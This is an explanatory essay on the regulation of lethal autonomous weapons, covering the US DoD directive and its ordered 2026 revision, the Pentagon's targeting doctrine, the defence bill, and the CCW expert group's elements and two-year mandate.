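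The objection that killing by machine is wrong in itself is hardest to defend when the machine would save lives. Suppose attacks by aircrews near villages killed ten civilians a month and autonomous weapons would kill six. Someone who holds the objection would have to accept four more deaths a month. This is not absurd, since governments have banned blinding lasers without first proving that the alternatives cause less suffering overall. But the families of those four people could reasonably ask whose dignity a ban on autonomous weapons protects.

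The objection hardly applies to the ship, because nobody is aboard a missile, but it does apply to the armoured vehicles near the village, which have crews. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly but allow some that target tanks. This distinction makes good legal sense, since a tank is easier to identify than a soldier who is trying to surrender. It makes less moral sense if the wrong is letting software decide that somebody will die, because the software would be making the same decision about the tank's crew.

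## Rules that governments have adopted or are negotiating

The treaty that the ICRC wants does not exist yet, so each government decides for itself, within the general law of armed conflict, how much a weapon may do without a person. The United States published its policy in a directive on autonomy in weapon systems, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023.

### The American directive

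The central rule of the Department of Defense directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack. An officer can exercise that judgement before launch, when setting a loitering munition's limits.

The directive doesn't ban any kind of weapon either. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office behind the 2023 revision, told reporters so at the time and called the new text "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that little had changed, but considered the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

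Much of the text deals with making weapons behave as commanders expect. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and test again when engineers change the software. Before a weapon enters service, they must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct a fault. Operators need controls that show the weapon's state and how to switch its functions on and off. The limits on area and time described earlier apply from the design stage.

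The department asks for unintended engagements to be reduced to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. It does not ask for the lowest possible risk, because that would mean never firing the weapon. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, so two officials could read the same test results for the munitions over the forest, with their 63% chance of at least one wrong attack, and disagree about whether to approve the munitions.

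Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Before development, they examine the design, the test plans, a preliminary legal review and the danger to people and objects that are not targets. Before the weapon enters service, they check that the tests, training and legal review have been completed.

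Approval covers only the weapon and uses that the officials examined. A munition approved for attacking rocket launchers in forests would probably need a new review before anyone used it against lorries on roads near towns, because the targets and surroundings would be substantially different.

The exemptions matter as much as the review. The examples below apply the directive's wording to weapons of the kinds discussed earlier.

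| Weapon and use | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| A drone that homes in on a truck an operator has picked | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Aegis or Patriot in automatic mode, with an operator watching, against a missile attack on a crewed ship or base | No, because it is local defence |
| A supervised automatic weapon that protects an uncrewed vessel on deployment | No |
| An automatic jammer that disables equipment without lethal or physical force | No |
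| A loitering munition that searches a forest and chooses its own targets | Yes |

The exemption from senior review for local defence weapons makes sense when missiles arrive within seconds, but it covers the kind of system that killed Lt. White in 2003. Exempt weapons still have to pass testing and legal review, and their operators still need training. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for non-exempt weapons if there is an urgent military need.

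DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon refuses to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The public therefore cannot tell how strict the three reviewing officials are, or learn from any decision they have made to reject a weapon or attach conditions to one.

### The order to revise it

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the new version to fit a wider policy of removing unnecessary barriers to military AI while keeping it reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

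The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. Under a strict reading, a munition that has lost its radio link to jamming over a forest is not controllable, because nobody can monitor or correct it. Officials could argue that a timer and a boundary provide enough correction. How the Pentagon resolves this question will probably matter more than the general call for speed.

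A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He was particularly worried about bases abroad, where an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting the host country's civilians, leading the host to withdraw American rights to its bases or airspace. Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent this, and whether allies had received briefings about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory. He had received no reply when he spoke to the news site NOTUS about a week after sending the letter.

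Two former officials were calmer about the memorandum. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change in it. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, agreed that it was not a dramatic break and thought 90 days was enough for modest changes to the directive. But he warned in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that moving fast without proper testing was "a catastrophe waiting to happen".

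The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No official text or established news report confirms that the Pentagon has issued a new version, and the 2023 directive remains the latest public one. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans to bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, which should begin operating by October 2027.

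The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict AI that the military depends on. Experts trace this to a dispute with Anthropic, which had insisted that its AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. According to Breaking Defense, the government cancelled Anthropic's federal contracts on the grounds that the company was a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic challenged this in two parallel lawsuits.

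### Targeting doctrine and the defence bill

The Pentagon has not released the revised targeting doctrine, although it is not classified. Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV republished Bloomberg's report. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with people initiating actions, and anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor. A chapter on the future adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

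Those words express an expectation and do not authorise a weapon. Elsewhere the doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing. It also states that AI-assisted decisions need clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That may well be true of the department's AI software, but Aegis and Patriot crews have long been able to let their systems fire automatically. The official's reply also does not specify which decisions count as critical. Switching on automatic mode could be one, and the software could then control every launch that follows.

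Another official went further in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying the department maintains in the directive that an operator has always been in the loop when troops use autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text does not require an operator in the loop. It defines a class of weapons that can attack without further action from an operator and sets out how to get them approved.

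Congress could turn part of this policy into law. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military from letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon would also have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety tests. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it in June 2026, and both chambers would still have to agree on a final text.

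The duty to report incidents looks more useful than the sentence about judgement, which repeats the directive's phrase without explaining it. Regular reports would give Congress some of the evidence that is missing from the friendly-fire cases. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned that any policy on this technology may be out of date six months later. That is a reason to keep detailed technical limits out of a statute, but it hardly applies to a duty to report accidents.

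### Where other governments stand

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that meet in Geneva. Its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, which bind only the states that join them. The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

Several governments stated their positions at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. The automatic transcript, published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records Russia saying that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons and that it sees no convincing case for new restrictions. Russia called human control important for complying with the law but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. Under that approach, a state could count a commander's instructions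 before launch as human control, and other states would have no grounds to object.

Britain welcomed the talks and wanted them to stay in Geneva, with legal, military and technical experts taking part. It asked for a next step that could attract broad support, but did not say whether the result should be binding. China said it supports the continuous development of rules for new technologies within the convention. It also spoke of "consensus-based negotiations", but these were meant to settle the group's next mandate, so the statement did not commit China to negotiating a treaty.

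Austria wants a treaty. Its delegate said that people must always remain in control of autonomous weapons, and that without common rules, many differing national interpretations could undermine the law. After ten years of discussion, Austria saw no use in another mandate to deliberate.

NATO is not a party to the convention, and its members disagree. The United States argued for a non-binding document in a working paper on 4 November 2026. Nine days later, Belgium joined Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in asking for a new protocol. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes these papers and the decision that followed in the most detail, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

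Most governments are closer to Austria's position. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. But a vote for negotiations commits a government to little, and fewer states had endorsed the Geneva draft as a starting point. In August the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 that were ready to negotiate from it, including 66 parties to the convention, barely half of its membership.

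### What the expert group agreed in September

In 2023, the convention's parties asked a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", in the words of a United Nations summary (2025). The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

The elements begin by describing the weapons. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes them as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening. The final version excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out an attack decides on the specific target and the timing. A drone that finishes its dive at a truck chosen by its operator would therefore seem to be excluded. The American directive similarly treats such a drone as semi-autonomous.

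The elements call for states to use the weapons under a responsible human chain of command and to place suitable limits on the kinds of target and on an operation's duration, area and scale. Where feasible, a person should be able to stop or disable the weapon. The elements also call for measures against biased data and automation bias, and they rule out transferring responsibility to a machine. Armed forces that already follow the American directive would have to change little.

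The text lost some of its stricter provisions as it was redrafted. Earlier drafts limited autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, but the July 2026 draft did not. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for this limit to be restored and gave the example of a bus that has carried soldiers but returned to civilian use before the weapon strikes it. The ICRC also wanted a ban on weapons that target people, partly because police forces or criminals might get hold of them.

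Neither addition succeeded. The July draft still prohibited weapons whose effects a user could not anticipate and limit as the law requires, and the ICRC had urged states to keep that paragraph. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC later complained that a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was missing from the final document. Austria told the September meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. They could do this because the group treated every part of the text as open until the whole was agreed.

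The ICRC concluded that the elements do little more than confirm general principles of existing law. That seems a fair description of their legal content, but governments that disagree about a treaty have now accepted the same list of practical limits. A commander can also apply a limit on area or duration more easily than a phrase about meaningful control.

### The two-year mandate and its verb

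The convention's review conference ran from 16 November 2026 to the early hours of 21 November. It endorsed the elements and gave the expert group two more years. The new mandate uses the verb "elaborate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that states now had a mandate "to elaborate within two years", and A News quotes the conference president referring to the "elaboration" of an instrument.

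Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, gives the verb as "develop", probably a translation from the French. It reports that the choice of verb mattered because some delegations had refused "negotiate", which suggests bargaining over a treaty. The change from "formulate" in 2023 is a modest advance, since the group must now write the document itself and not just its elements.

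The adopted mandate borrowed from the competing proposals, as the figures from 日本時事新聞 show.

| Proposal or decision | What the group would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium and five others | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
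| Adopted mandate | A document of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The mandate leaves the main dispute open. In its 2028 report, the group is to recommend a legal form for the document, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. It must also consider whether existing law needs further development. The parties have not agreed which weapons to prohibit. Because the group has to adopt the report by consensus, the United States or Russia could block a recommendation for a protocol, and Austria could block one that ruled it out.

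It has 20 days of meetings to do this; it needed 30 for the elements. The November conference could not agree on an agenda or rules of procedure. Nakamitsu said that a binding instrument was still possible, while Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Both descriptions are accurate, but consensus on binding rules by 2028 looks unlikely unless the United States and Russia change their positions.

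### The case for binding rules and the case against

National policy is easy to change, which may be the best argument for a treaty. A president needed only one paragraph to order the American directive rewritten within 90 days, and the Pentagon can waive its own senior review. A government can also withdraw from a treaty, but it usually has to give notice and explain itself to the other members. Common rules would also help forces that fight together, which may now disagree about what a weapon can lawfully do on its own.

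Supporters can point out that the convention's parties banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because several armed forces already have and value them. Campaigners think this makes delay more dangerous, since armies will be less willing to give up weapons they have bought and trained with.

The United States replies that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomy, used well, can reduce the danger to civilians. It prefers a non-binding document because states could apply it without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changes. The argument about revision is good, but the argument about speed is weaker. Under the American timetable, the first version would have appeared two years after the date that Austria and its partners proposed for a draft protocol, although ratifying the protocol would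 have taken some of that time.

A treaty would also bind only the states that joined. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it wanted effective rules instead of legally binding ones, and that all the states with advanced technology needed to take part. If Japan accepted a ban while Russia, China and North Korea stayed out, it would give up weapons that its neighbours kept. Even so, a protocol without the major powers could influence the many countries that buy weapons from its members. The protocol banning blinding lasers had 111 parties by May 2026.

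Compliance would be difficult to check under either kind of agreement. A software update can make a drone autonomous without changing how it looks, so inspectors would need access to code and test records that armies keep secret. There is more evidence on the battlefield of whether forces obeyed limits on use, such as a maximum search area, but investigators would still have to establish what limits the commander had set before launch. A binding rule would at least give them a standard for judging the commander's order.

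### Do any of these texts cover airspace?

These documents regulate the use of force, and none sets rules for sharing the air. The American directive has no provision on corridors, altitudes or coordination with other airspace users. It directs commanders only to integrate autonomous weapons into mission planning "as appropriate", and it excludes unarmed drones. Its limits on area and time concern where and when a weapon completes its attacks, so they do not govern the 30 km a munition flies to reach the forest.

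The June memorandum does not mention airspace either, and the reported parts of the targeting doctrine deal with choosing and attacking targets. In Geneva, the chair of the expert group said the agreed elements cover the description of the weapons, the applicable law, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. A geographical limit on an operation could help planners draw a zone around it, but a helicopter crew would still need to be told about the zone.

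A loitering munition flying to a lawful target could therefore comply with all of these texts and still hit a medical helicopter. The airspace control authority and the planners who write the daily order remain responsible for preventing such collisions, and American doctrine is still unsettled on whether to treat these munitions as aircraft or shells. Gallego's question about weapons crossing allied territory comes closest to the problem, but he asked whether allies had been briefed, not who would keep the weapons clear of allied aircraft.
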